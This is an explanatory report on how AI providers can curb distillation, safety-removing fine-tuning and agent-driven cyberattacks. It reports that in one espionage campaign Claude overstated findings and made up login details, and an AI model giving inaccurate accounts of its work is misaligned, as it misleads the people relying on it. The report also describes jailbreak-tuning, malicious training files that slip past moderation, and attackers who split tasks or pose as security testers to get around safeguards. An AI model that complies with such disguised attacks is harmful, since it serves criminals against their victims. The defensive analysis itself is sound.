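The companies reached Claude through resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with requests from unrelated customers.

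Anthropic made the attribution itself and expressed high confidence in it. It said other companies had seen the same actors in some cases, but outsiders cannot check the account records. Anthropic also competes with the three companies it accused, and it used the announcement to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations.

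### Larger campaigns later in 2026

In June, Anthropic told US lawmakers in a letter that operators affiliated with Alibaba had run a bigger campaign. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports the letter's figures as 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June.

Anthropic's September figures were larger. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba and more than 23 million to Moonshot between May and July, and 12.1 million to DeepSeek in two weeks of July. Better detection may explain some of the increase since February, but the campaigns continued after Anthropic announced its first countermeasures.

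Some of the newer campaigns would be harder to recognise from their prompts. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, sent them Claude's answers and kept exchanges for training. Real customers' questions are more varied than the repetitive prompts of February. SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, so limiting SenseTime's own accounts would not have prevented this.

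In a joint advisory on 8 September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made similar accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, the international brand of Zhipu. The agencies said these companies had copied models from several American providers since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that the agencies inferred this awareness and presented no direct evidence of state direction.

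In the advisory, the agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied by mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after the first versions of R1 and V3 came out. DeepSeek continued to update V3 that year, so the agencies may have meant a later version.

Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from the Chinese newspaper Global Times when it reported Anthropic's June accusation. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, who saw the accusation as an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and noted that distillation is common across the industry. Anthropic agrees that the technique is common but objects to copying without permission, through fake accounts and from a country where it does not offer the service.

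### Why copiers need so many accounts

Sixteen million exchanges across 24,000 accounts is an average of about 670 per account, which is not alarming for a developer. Averages in other campaigns are just as unremarkable.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies, reported in February | 16 million | 24,000 | 670 |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 1,150 |
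| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 1,500 | 270 |
| Moonshot's forwarded requests, ten days | 300,000 | 5,380 | 56 |

Averages can hide a lot of variation. If Moonshot made its 3.4 million exchanges in the February total through fewer than 1,000 accounts, those accounts averaged more than 3,400 each. But the accounts that Xiaomi, the electronics maker, used in its campaign averaged only about 13 exchanges a day. A programmer working with an AI agent could easily exceed that in a morning.

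The number of accounts a copier needs equals the total volume divided by what one account can deliver before the provider bans it:

accounts needed = total volume ÷ (daily limit per account × days each account lasts)

How well a per-account limit deters bulk use depends on the price of a new account. If each account can make 100 exchanges a day and lasts a week, 16 million exchanges require about 23,000 accounts. Halving the daily limit raises that to about 46,000. The additional 23,000 accounts would cost $46,000 at a hypothetical price of $2 each, or more than $1.1 million at a hypothetical $50 each.

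That price seems to be low. Resellers of farmed credit can apparently afford at most about $15 per account. At that price, the 24,000 accounts in the February case would have cost $360,000, which is little for a company developing a leading model. The copier may not have to pay all of it. Uren points out that students, programmers and hobbyists also pay for the grey market in AI access, and that the conversation records used for distillation are a by-product.

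Copiers probably use thousands of accounts to avoid detection, survive bans and take advantage of free credit. Rate limits alone do not explain why they use so many. An account on OpenAI's top tier can send 15,000 requests a minute, or 16 million in about 18 hours. At three cents for a short exchange with GPT-6 Astra, those 16 million requests would cost $480,000, so under the monthly spending limit they would take three months or three accounts.

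### Limiting bulk misuse without stopping honest customers

A provider can lower the limit on each account, find bad accounts sooner or make new accounts more expensive. Halving the limit and halving the time before a ban have the same effect on how many accounts a copier needs, but the lower limit also restricts every honest customer.

Rate limits would have to be very low to stop campaigns like Xiaomi's, and developers already complain about the existing ones. In *Gemini API 429 RESOURCE_EXHAUSTED*, a post on Google's developer forum from April 2026, a developer who appeared to meet the Tier 2 criteria described a product that could no longer generate images. One Google page showed the higher tier, but the system still applied the lower tier's $250 cap. In *Why is my OpenAI account not moving to Tier 2 automatically?*, a user under OpenAI's older rules had waited ten days before realising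 that the upgrade also required $50 in spending. These posts don't show how common such problems are, but the sums involved would be small for a company copying a model.

A manual review when a customer reaches a limit is less disruptive than a permanent refusal. OpenAI suggests manual reviews and hard caps for individual users to developers who build products on its models. It also advises them to consider offering bulk processing and automated social media posting only to trusted customers. This is a stricter standard than OpenAI sets for its own top tier, which requires $500 in purchases.

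Linking accounts by their behaviour lets a provider ban a whole network at once. Anthropic tries to attribute suspicious accounts to an organisation so that it can act against them together. The US agencies recommend looking for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and for subscriptions with far more use than is normal for one person. SecureWorld reports that the advisory also lists similar registration and payment details as a sign.

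None of these signs is conclusive. A company's employees may share a card and a network, and a new customer moving an established product from another provider may use a full allowance on the first day. Copiers can also vary these details. Alibaba used nearly 5,000 accounts with disposable email addresses, virtual cards and connections that appeared to come from ordinary homes. When Anthropic banned them, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool of accounts, some of which also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Banning a shared pool can interrupt several copiers, but the overlap makes it harder to tell which company sent which requests.

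Sharing technical indicators between companies can help when a copier moves to another provider. Anthropic says that Zhipu tried to copy the cybersecurity skills of Anthropic's Fable model, gave up because of the safeguards, and turned to an older Claude model and a model from another American company. A warning from Anthropic could help the other company recognise the same operation. Anthropic says it already shares such indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. ASIS International reports that the White House also plans to help companies coordinate.

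SecureWorld notes that competing AI companies have no established way to share information at the scale the agencies want, and that the advisory does not specify who would organise the sharing or what legal protection participants would have. A mistaken warning could also cause an honest customer to lose access to several providers at once. It would be safer to share technical details of a network and let each provider check its own accounts than to circulate a list of banned customers.

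Stricter checks on special programmes affect fewer people than lower rate limits for everyone. Anthropic said in February that fraudsters most often exploited its educational accounts, security research programmes and startup programmes, and that it had strengthened verification for all three. This makes the accounts that copiers find most useful harder to get. The extra checks affect students, researchers and founders, some of whom have few documents to prove their identity, but not paying companies with heavy traffic. Anthropic can also require an identity check when it sees signs of resale or use from an unsupported country.

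The US agencies also recommend that providers subtly alter their responses to suspected copiers, for example by reducing the depth of reasoning, so that the copied answers are less useful. Providers would not tell the suspected copiers, who might otherwise switch accounts. But a customer who was wrongly suspected would then receive worse answers without knowing there was anything to appeal. SecureWorld warns that legitimate heavy users may now wonder whether this is happening to them. Anthropic uses a less selective measure. Claude now summarises its internal reasoning before it responds, which makes the transcripts less valuable for training a rival. Anthropic does not need to identify copiers for this to work, but the summaries are also less useful to customers who want to inspect the full reasoning.

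## Access to fine-tuning

A customer may need only one small fine-tuning job to remove a model's refusals, whereas a company copying a model needs millions of exchanges. Rate limits do little to stop a single job, so the provider has to judge the job and the customer who submits it.

### What the customer changes

The customer uploads a file of example prompts, each paired with the answer the model should give. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* sets a minimum of ten examples and recommends starting with 50. The provider then trains its model on the file by adjusting the weights, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour. Training takes minutes or hours. The provider keeps the finished model on its own servers and gives the customer a name for it, which the customer's software uses in place of the standard model's name.

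Most reasons for fine-tuning a model are mundane. OpenAI's examples include writing better code in a particular programming language and summarising text in a fixed format. A training file can also hold many more examples than a prompt, and the customer does not have to send them again with every request.

A prompt affects only its own conversation, and the model can refuse it. Fine-tuning changes the model itself, which can alter what it refuses, and the change applies to every later request until someone deletes or retires the tuned model. The provider can still inspect the tuned model, watch how the customer uses it and switch it off, which it cannot do with a model the customer has downloaded.

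### How little it takes

Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) describes a 2023 experiment in which fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples, for less than $0.20, removed much of its trained tendency to refuse harmful requests. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025), by Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, found that models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could still be fine-tuned to comply fully with requests for help with serious crimes.

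Both results come from researchers' tests of the services, not criminal cases, so they don't measure how often misusers do this. They do show that price is a poor barrier. In 2024 OpenAI charged $25 per million tokens of training on GPT-4o, so a law firm with a large archive would pay far more than a misuser with ten examples. Metered pricing can deter spammers, but it does little here because the misuser needs very little training data.

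Customers can weaken a model's safeguards without meaning to. The 2023 experiment also found that models fine-tuned on popular, harmless datasets answered more harmful requests than before, though the effect was smaller than with harmful examples. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that harmless examples alone can compromise a model's safety training. A provider that finds weakened refusals in a customer's model therefore has good reason to block the model, but much less reason to ban the customer.

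### Four points at which a provider can check

A provider can check who may fine-tune, what is in the training file, how the tuned model behaves and how the customer uses it.

In August 2024, OpenAI opened GPT-4o fine-tuning to developers on every paid usage tier, according to *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (OpenAI, 2024). For about the first month, it also gave each organisation a million free training tokens a day. A provider can be more selective by verifying organisations or approving customers one at a time, but neither check stops someone who takes over an approved account.

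Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its cloud, screens the training file before training starts. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* lists the categories it screens for as violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If the file contains material above a set severity, the job fails and Microsoft tells the customer which categories caused the failure. Customers cannot change the thresholds. The list does not include fraud or hacking, two of the more likely reasons for wanting a model without refusals.

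Filters also miss malicious files whose individual examples look harmless. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, ran the training data for several known attacks through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flagged nothing in most of the files. In one file where only 1% of the examples were malicious, the tool flagged some of the harmless examples, including a passage about death, but none of the malicious ones.

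After training, the provider can test the tuned model. OpenAI assesses each one in 13 categories, such as advice on illicit acts and instructions for self-harm. If too many answers in a category fail, OpenAI blocks the model from deployment and tells the customer which categories it failed. This helps honest customers fix their training files, but misusers get the same information.

Standard tests give the model harmful requests in plain language. Several of the malicious models that Egler and colleagues studied seemed fairly safe on such tests and behaved badly only under conditions the attacker knew about. *CANARY* (2026) proposes examining the model's internal activity instead of its answers, because routine tests can miss the effect when only 1–5% of the training examples are malicious. A company that hosts the model is well placed to do this because it has full access to the model's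 internals.

A provider can also repair the tuned model without first deciding whether the customer is malicious. In *SLDR*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) train a small add-on that restores safe behaviour and switch it on only when a request looks malicious. In one test on Meta's Llama 3.1, it cut the average score for harmful output from 11.54 to 0.08, while the model remained as accurate at the customer's task. This would suit customers who weaken a model by accident, because they could keep their tuned model. But Li and colleagues found that defences designed for one stage of fine-tuning rarely work against attacks at another, so a provider could not safely rely on a repair alone.

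The last check is monitoring. OpenAI said in 2024 that it continuously ran automated safety tests on fine-tuned models and monitored their use. OpenAI's *Safety checks* warns that an entire organisation can lose access after repeated violations. Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs*, concluded that checks that judge training examples or requests one at a time are fundamentally limited in what they can prevent. Monitoring also begins only once the customer has the model, so some harm may occur before the provider reacts.

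### An AI auditor

Egler and colleagues tried checking the training file and the model together. Their auditor was an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4, with six tools. It could read individual training examples, get a summary of the whole file, and question both the original model and the tuned one. It could also run a standard test of 330 harmful requests, adapt that test to anything suspicious in the training file, and write and run code. The auditor chose which tools to use and then gave the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10.

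The test set contained eight malicious models, which reproduced attacks from published research, and five benign ones. All 13 were OpenAI models that the researchers had fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. The benign models included some deliberately hard cases, such as one trained on text in Kashmiri, a language with little training data. Egler and colleagues audited each model 20 times, for 160 audits of malicious models and 100 of benign ones.

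| Method | Malicious audits caught with no false alarms | Caught at 1% false alarms | Caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Reading training examples only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Full set of tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |
| Ten audits and a reviewing agent, with two tools | 49.4% | 50.7% | 55.8% |

With the full set of tools, the auditor caught 56.2% of malicious fine-tuning jobs at a false-alarm rate of 1%, nearly three times the share caught by the standard test alone. It caught every type of attack at least some of the time, and did worst on a model whose training data contained no visible sign of harm.

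The 1% false-alarm rate is uncertain because it comes from a single false alarm in 100 audits. The true rate could plausibly be as high as 5% even if the audits were fully independent, and 20 audits of the same model are not. A threshold strict enough to avoid that false alarm would have cut the detection rate to 6.2%. Having a second agent review ten audits seems more reliable. This version caught almost half of the malicious jobs with no false alarms, even though its agents could only read training examples and question the models.

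Some of the high scores for benign models were also partly justified. The Kashmiri model occasionally answered harmful requests, although its answers were not especially helpful or coherent. Egler and colleagues labelled it benign because nobody had meant to weaken it. A provider might still reasonably want to hold back such a model, in which case the alarm would be false only about the customer's intent.

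Cost is not much of an obstacle to auditing fine-tuning jobs. An audit that used only the training examples and questions to the models cost about $1, while the researchers paid OpenAI an average of $120 per training job. Using the full set of tools costs more, but a provider could spend $10 auditing each job and still use less than a tenth of what the researchers paid for it.

### What the rates mean for 10,000 jobs

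Suppose a provider receives 10,000 fine-tuning jobs, 10 of them malicious. The number 10 is invented, but malicious jobs are probably a small minority. The auditor's rates of 56.2% and 1% would give roughly the following results.

| | Malicious jobs | Honest jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 10 | 9,990 |
| Flagged | 6 | 100 |
| Passed | 4 | 9,890 |

The provider would flag about 106 of the 10,000 jobs, and only about 5% of those would be malicious, so it would stop about 18 honest customers for every misuser it caught. The auditor correctly clears 99% of honest jobs, but there are 999 honest jobs for every malicious one, so its false alarms outnumber the malicious jobs it catches. If 100 of the 10,000 jobs were malicious instead of 10, 36% of the flagged jobs would be malicious.

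An automatic ban for every flagged customer would therefore be hard to defend. Human review is more practical. At an hour each, 106 reviews would take one person less than three weeks, and the reviewer could ask the customer what the model is for. But the workload grows with the number of fine-tuning jobs. OpenAI has reported that thousands of organisations trained hundreds of thousands of models after it opened its fine-tuning service in August 2023. At a 1% false-alarm rate, 200,000 honest jobs would produce 2,000 false alarms.

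Human review does not catch the four malicious jobs that the auditor passes. Misusers can also try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 56.2% chance of detection, a misuser who submitted two jobs would get at least one through 68% of the time. The auditor is much more useful if a customer caught on the first attempt cannot open another account, so the problem of easily obtained identities applies here too.

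### What a false alarm costs

*Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, describes how a small version of GPT-4.1 failed OpenAI's safety tests after a customer trained it to turn questions about data into analysis plans. The customer retrained with the same settings and an older file that had previously passed, but the model failed again. A reply said that OpenAI had released an update to stop this from happening again, and that the customer might need to wait a day or two before resubmitting a rejected job.

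The update suggests that OpenAI was at fault. The customer lost time on at least two training runs, on working out what had gone wrong, and on waiting. A few days matter little to a hobbyist but could delay a company's product launch.

In another thread, *Fine-tuning blocked*, OpenAI rejected a customer's training file as unsafe for its newer models, although the same file worked with GPT-3.5. The customer had run every example through OpenAI's public moderation tool at a very sensitive setting, and it flagged nothing. The error message did not identify the offending examples, so the customer had no obvious way to fix the file. Another user in the thread complained that they had invested time and money in a dataset and OpenAI blocked it a month later.

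Outsiders cannot tell whether that file was harmless. Its clean result from the moderation tool is weak evidence, since most of the malicious files in the auditing study also passed. A misuser could post the same complaint. But an honest customer who receives no explanation can only guess at what to change. Microsoft reduces the harm to such customers somewhat by not charging for jobs that its safety checks block.

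### OpenAI closes its service

OpenAI is ending self-serve fine-tuning in stages. According to the timeline it publishes with its list of retiring models, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model could no longer start from 7 May 2026. On 2 July, OpenAI stopped accepting training jobs from organisations that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. Active customers can create new jobs until 6 January 2027.

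Customers can keep using their fine-tuned models until OpenAI retires the base models. It will retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" versions on 14 January 2027, so a customer who fine-tunes GPT-4.1 on the last permitted day will normally be able to use the result for about a week. OpenAI gave three months' notice of this retirement, although its policy is to give at least six months for generally available models unless safety or compliance concerns require less. It may let some developers pay for dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date.

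OpenAI gave customers a commercial reason for the shutdown. *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes a company email saying that newer models follow instructions much better, that prompting is now "cheaper and faster", and that fewer customers need fine-tuning. Some developers had other theories, including one in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* who suspected that OpenAI was short of computing power. Neither explanation involves misuse, and the email is not evidence that OpenAI considered the safety problem unmanageable.

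Whatever the motive, the closure stops misusers from buying fine-tuning through a new OpenAI account. The July rule favours customers with recent activity, which is a reasonable sign that they need the service but a weak sign of good intentions. The rule also makes some stolen accounts more valuable, because a thief who takes over an active customer's account may get access to fine-tuning, which OpenAI no longer sells to new customers.

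### What other providers offer

Other companies still sell fine-tuning, on varying terms.

| Provider | Models available for fine-tuning | Customers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 family | Active existing customers, until 6 January 2027 |
| Microsoft | GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | Existing customers |
| Microsoft | GPT-5, by reinforcement fine-tuning | Restricted access |
| Google Cloud | Selected Gemini models | Cloud customers |
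| Amazon | Mainly its own Nova models | Cloud customers |

Microsoft extended access to GPT-4o fine-tuning for its current customers and expected to be the only provider offering it from April 2026. Developers using other providers had until 31 March to move to Microsoft. This arrangement favors existing customers, but anyone who planned ahead could become one.

Microsoft introduced reinforcement fine-tuning for GPT-5 in May 2026. This method trains the model using scores on its own answers rather than having it copy examples. Microsoft described the release as "gated" general availability, meaning not every customer gets access automatically.

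Google Cloud's *Tuning API* offers supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples, for a range of Gemini models. Customers can use images, audio and video as well as text, so Google has more kinds of material to screen. Stanford HAI's brief reports that training on image datasets weakened safeguards too.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells fine-tuning through its Bedrock service. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists several Nova models and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. When Haiku became generally available for fine-tuning in November 2024, AWS said Bedrock was the only fully managed service for fine-tuning a Claude model. The list may overstate what is currently available, because it includes Nova Canvas, an image model that AWS scheduled for retirement in September 2026.

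Misusers gain less from fine-tuning older models. Removing a model's refusals does not make it more capable, so a tuned GPT-4o can help with a crime only as well as a model from 2024 can. Misusers could instead retrain downloadable models, which are now more capable than GPT-4o. Screening customers therefore matters more for GPT-5 than for GPT-4o, and Microsoft's restrictions on GPT-5 would be worth keeping even if they inconvenienced some honest customers.

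## Agent tools that act on their own

Someone who can persuade an ordinary model to assist with misuse does not need to fine-tune one. How much the model can do depends largely on its tools. For example, a chat model can list the steps for moving a company's website to a new host for a person to follow, while an agent carries out the steps itself and leaves the person to check the result.

### From advice to labour

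An agent works in a loop. The model writes a request for an action, such as running a program or opening a web page. Software carries out the action and returns the result, which the model reads before requesting the next action. The loop can run for hours, and one agent can give parts of a job to other agents that work at the same time.

Agent tools come with fairly ordinary plans, such as ChatGPT Pro, which includes the programming agent Codex. Anthropic has a similar agent, Claude Code. Customers can also download software that connects a model to other programs, and Anthropic found several attackers using public frameworks built for security testing. Removing agent tools from the cheaper plans would therefore inconvenience beginners more than attackers, who can download the missing parts.

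Attackers used to need skilled people for every break-in, so a small group could handle only a few at a time. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gives an example in which Claude worked on part of an attack for one to four hours, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the break-in. At that rate, one person could keep about 25 such jobs going at once. The operator also needs less expertise. In the 2026 data thefts that Anthropic investigated, the operators often did not understand the systems they were stealing from and left the details to the model.

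### Four campaigns that used Claude

Some of the fullest public accounts of agent misuse come from Anthropic's reports on people it has banned.

| Campaign | Targets | Claude's share of the work | Account used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data extortion, 2025 | At least 17 organisations in a month | No figure given | Type not stated |
| Espionage, September 2025 | About 30 organisations, a handful breached | 80–90% of tactical work | Type not stated |
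| ShinyHunters affiliates, 2026 | Many companies, including a software provider with about 200 affected customers | "Nearly all" in the software provider's case | Partly a victim's stolen API key |
| Lone hacktivist, spring 2026 | 42 organisations, at least 14 breached | No figure given | Stolen API keys |

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes the data-extortion campaign, in which one criminal used Claude Code to break into government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions, copy sensitive files and threaten to publish them. Claude also analysed the victims' finances to set the ransoms, and wrote notes demanding between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin. The criminal had told Claude this was authorised security testing. Anthropic's reconstruction of a session indicates that the criminal had also turned off the agent's requests for confirmation.

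Anthropic banned the accounts and began building a classifier for this type of activity, which suggests that its existing filters did not reliably catch it. The company did not say how it found the campaign or how many victims paid.

Anthropic attributes the espionage campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that targeted technology and chemical companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The operators posed as employees of security firms and divided the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate. The sustained activity led Anthropic to detect the campaign in mid-September 2025. Anthropic then spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as it identified them.

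The 80–90% figure is Anthropic's estimate, based on the speed, volume and pattern of the activity, and it covers only tactical work. People still picked the targets, approved the move from scouting to breaking in, and made the final decision about what to steal. Claude also overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting login details that did not work, so some of its work was wasted and a person had to check the rest.

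The strongest case in Anthropic's September 2026 report involves suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands money not to leak it. One of them breached a software provider and extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same attacker then copied login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. In another breach, the attackers started with a single stolen token and had full control of the victim's cloud systems roughly three hours later.

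The affiliates also stole AI keys during their break-ins and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. These attacks appeared to come from the key's owner. Anthropic says it detected and banned accounts linked to the group, but it explains how in less detail than it does for the espionage campaign.

The hacktivist, a French speaker working alone, spent a month attacking 42 organisations, including European political parties, media outlets and think tanks. A few years ago, a campaign of that size would probably have needed a team. The hacktivist mixed their requests with those of the keys' rightful owners, and used the stolen records to build a site where anyone could look up people connected with a political movement.

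Anthropic chose these cases because they were unusual, so they are weak evidence of how common such campaigns are. It also cautions against treating autonomy as a measure of harm, since a human directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins in the 2026 report. The attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, such as stolen passwords and unpatched software, and agents made it easier to do so in many places at once.

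None of the 2026 cyber cases involved Anthropic's most capable models, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic credits the safeguards on those models, though attackers may also have found its other models good enough. However, at least one group tried over a dozen ways to reach a pre-release Claude model, and all of them failed.

Anthropic does not say what plans the 2025 attackers had, so the reports don't show that anyone bought a higher tier to get agent tools. In a separate analysis, Anthropic found that whether misusers worked through the API or Claude Code had no bearing on how dangerous their actions were, and that the techniques they asked for were a better guide. It would therefore be a mistake for a provider to treat every Claude Code subscriber as a higher risk than every API customer.

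### How attackers now pay

Criminals now use stolen API keys to run attacks as well as reselling them. Bitsight, a cybersecurity company, followed 16 underground forums from February to August 2026 and found a seller offering an autonomous hacking tool that runs on stolen OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keys. Pogorelec (2026) explains in *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* that the buyer supplies the keys, a list of targets and a spending limit, while the keys' owners pay for the model.

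The seller claimed that the tool had produced 1,072 findings on 199 machines. Bitsight could not verify this, and a "finding" might be anything from a way into the machine to a trivial misconfiguration. Bitsight argues that the tool would be effective even if only a small part of the claim were true. Pogorelec also writes that the arrangement gets around the provider's safety training. A stolen key alone would not do that, because it changes who pays and who appears to be making the request but gives access to the same model that other customers use.

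Other attackers avoid the big providers altogether. Bitsight saw a sharp rise in forum mentions of open-weight models. One reseller listed an open-weight model at $0.053 per million input tokens, about 95% below the official price. Forum mentions measure interest rather than attacks, and they miss people who move to private channels. But researchers also told Axios in July that cost and restricted access were becoming weaker barriers as open-weight models approached the cyber abilities of the leading companies' models (*AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier*, 2026).

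On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC blamed the wide availability of attack frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Security professionals originally developed such frameworks to test their clients' defences.

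The NCSC added that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses and that the tools gave them no capability a typical attacker lacked. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent. This fits Anthropic's cases, and it means that a company that has put off routine updates for a year without being breached is now more likely to be breached.

### The price of breaking into a network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models by having them attack simulated company networks. Its hardest network, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls than the one it used in April, and AISI did not deliberately leave a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models compromised the network in every completed run without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. Its quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of computing,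 according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

The test conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. A customer using the public version would face refusals and monitoring, and a real company might notice the intruder and shut them out. The $168 is therefore a better estimate of what the labour costs than of what a successful crime would cost.

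Still, the labour is very cheap compared with what a criminal can hope to earn. The smallest ransom demand in the 2025 extortion campaign, $75,000, would pay for 446 runs at the median cost. Even if safeguards and defenders made each success a hundred times more expensive, it would cost $16,800, less than a quarter of that ransom. The $500 monthly cap on OpenAI's lowest paid usage tier would cover almost three median runs. A price high enough to deter a serious attacker would be more than ordinary developers could accept.

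The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt on the same network. More money would have helped an attacker with that model only if it bought access to a better one. Decisions about who gets a new model's full cyber abilities therefore matter far more than its price per token.

### Permission for each tool

A provider can offer agent tools separately. A student who wants help with a program needs an agent that can edit files and run code in a sealed environment, but seldom one that can connect to any computer on the internet. The provider could include the first two abilities in every plan and allow open network access only for customers whose identity or record gives it some reason to trust them. Most customers would lose little, and the provider would have fewer accounts to watch closely.

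Such permissions are easiest to enforce on computers that the provider runs. In both 2025 campaigns, the attackers connected Claude Code to hacking tools on machines they controlled, where they could change the settings. The provider still sees the model's requests to the software, since the model has to write each one. It could block requests for outside connections from accounts without permission, but a crude block would also stop a lot of legitimate work, because ordinary programs often connect to the internet to download a library or check the weather.

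### Caps on run time and parallel runs

Suppose an attacker wants to attack 30 organisations and each attempt takes five hours. Ten agents in parallel would finish in 15 hours. A single agent would need 150 hours, or just over six days, which gives the provider much more time to notice. A cap on parallel runs would affect few hobbyists, but a company that tests its software with dozens of agents at once would need an exemption.

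A cap on how long each agent can run is less useful. In the espionage campaign, Claude kept detailed notes that let the operators resume after an interruption, so a two-hour limit would have done little more than make them restart. It would be a greater nuisance to a programmer who leaves an agent working overnight. An attacker with many accounts can get around either kind of cap, just as they can with rate limits.

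### Confirmation before outside actions

Many agents can ask for approval before they do something with effects outside the customer's computer, such as sending an email or changing a live website. This protects honest customers from an agent's mistakes, but it does much less against misuse, because the misuser is the one giving approval. The criminal in the extortion campaign had turned confirmations off, and the spies used their own approval stages to keep control of the attack.

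Confirmation would be more useful if someone other than the customer had to give it. The attackers in both 2025 campaigns claimed to be authorised testers, and Claude had no good way to check. Before an agent probes an outside network, a provider could ask for proof that the network's owner has agreed, such as an email from the owner's security team. An honest tester should already have written permission, so this would add only some delay and paperwork. An attacker might forge the proof or take over the account that sends it, but would have to do so for every target, which would remove some of the advantage of working at scale.

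Training a model to respect limits also helps prevent accidents. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra stayed within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol did, which should reassure a company worried that an agent will access the wrong database. This training helps less when customers lie about what they have permission to do.

### Monitoring the whole task

As with distillation, each request in an attack can look harmless. Checking which machines on a network need updates and testing whether a password works are both routine maintenance. The same steps repeated against 30 unrelated organisations are much harder to explain as maintenance. A provider can detect this pattern only if it connects requests across conversations and, preferably, across accounts.

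With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI improved its safeguards' ability to use context from several conversations. For accounts that it assesses as higher risk, it also widened the context that its monitoring covers, and the model refuses a broader range of cyber requests. Assessed risk is a better basis for restrictions than the price of a plan, because it responds to evidence about the customer. But a thief with a stolen key may still get its owner's low risk rating.

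In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The improvement is large, but it is hard to tell how much protection it gives against an agent, because an attacker can rephrase a refused request and try again, but also has to get many steps past the model to finish the job. If the provider monitors the whole task, it can count the refused attempts as evidence of misuse, even if each looked like a misunderstanding at the time.

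Monitoring is the best suited of the four measures to stolen accounts, because an attack on dozens of strangers is suspicious no matter who owns the key. It also intrudes most on honest customers, because the provider must examine their work over days rather than one message at a time. Security testers will trigger many of the alarms, since their job involves the same steps as an attack. Anthropic expects testers and attackers to become harder to tell apart as more misusers adopt agents, because misusers' requests will reveal less about how dangerous they are.

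### The defenders' case for broad access

Anthropic justifies releasing such tools by arguing that the abilities that helped the spies also help defenders. Its investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the data from the espionage campaign. Anthropic benefits commercially from this argument, but government officials also see value in AI for defence. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said in November that AI "is enabling vulnerabilities to be found and fixed faster than ever". In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), Horne points to the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs many of the world's servers, which received fixes for more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month.

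The case for broad access is strongest for small organisations. A charity with one part-time technician is unlikely to apply to a cyber access programme, but it could use an ordinary agent to find computers that need updates. Attackers mostly exploit familiar weaknesses, so this basic work would remove many of their opportunities. If providers limited agents to large or long-standing customers, the charity would lose this help, but attackers could still use the agents with a stolen key.

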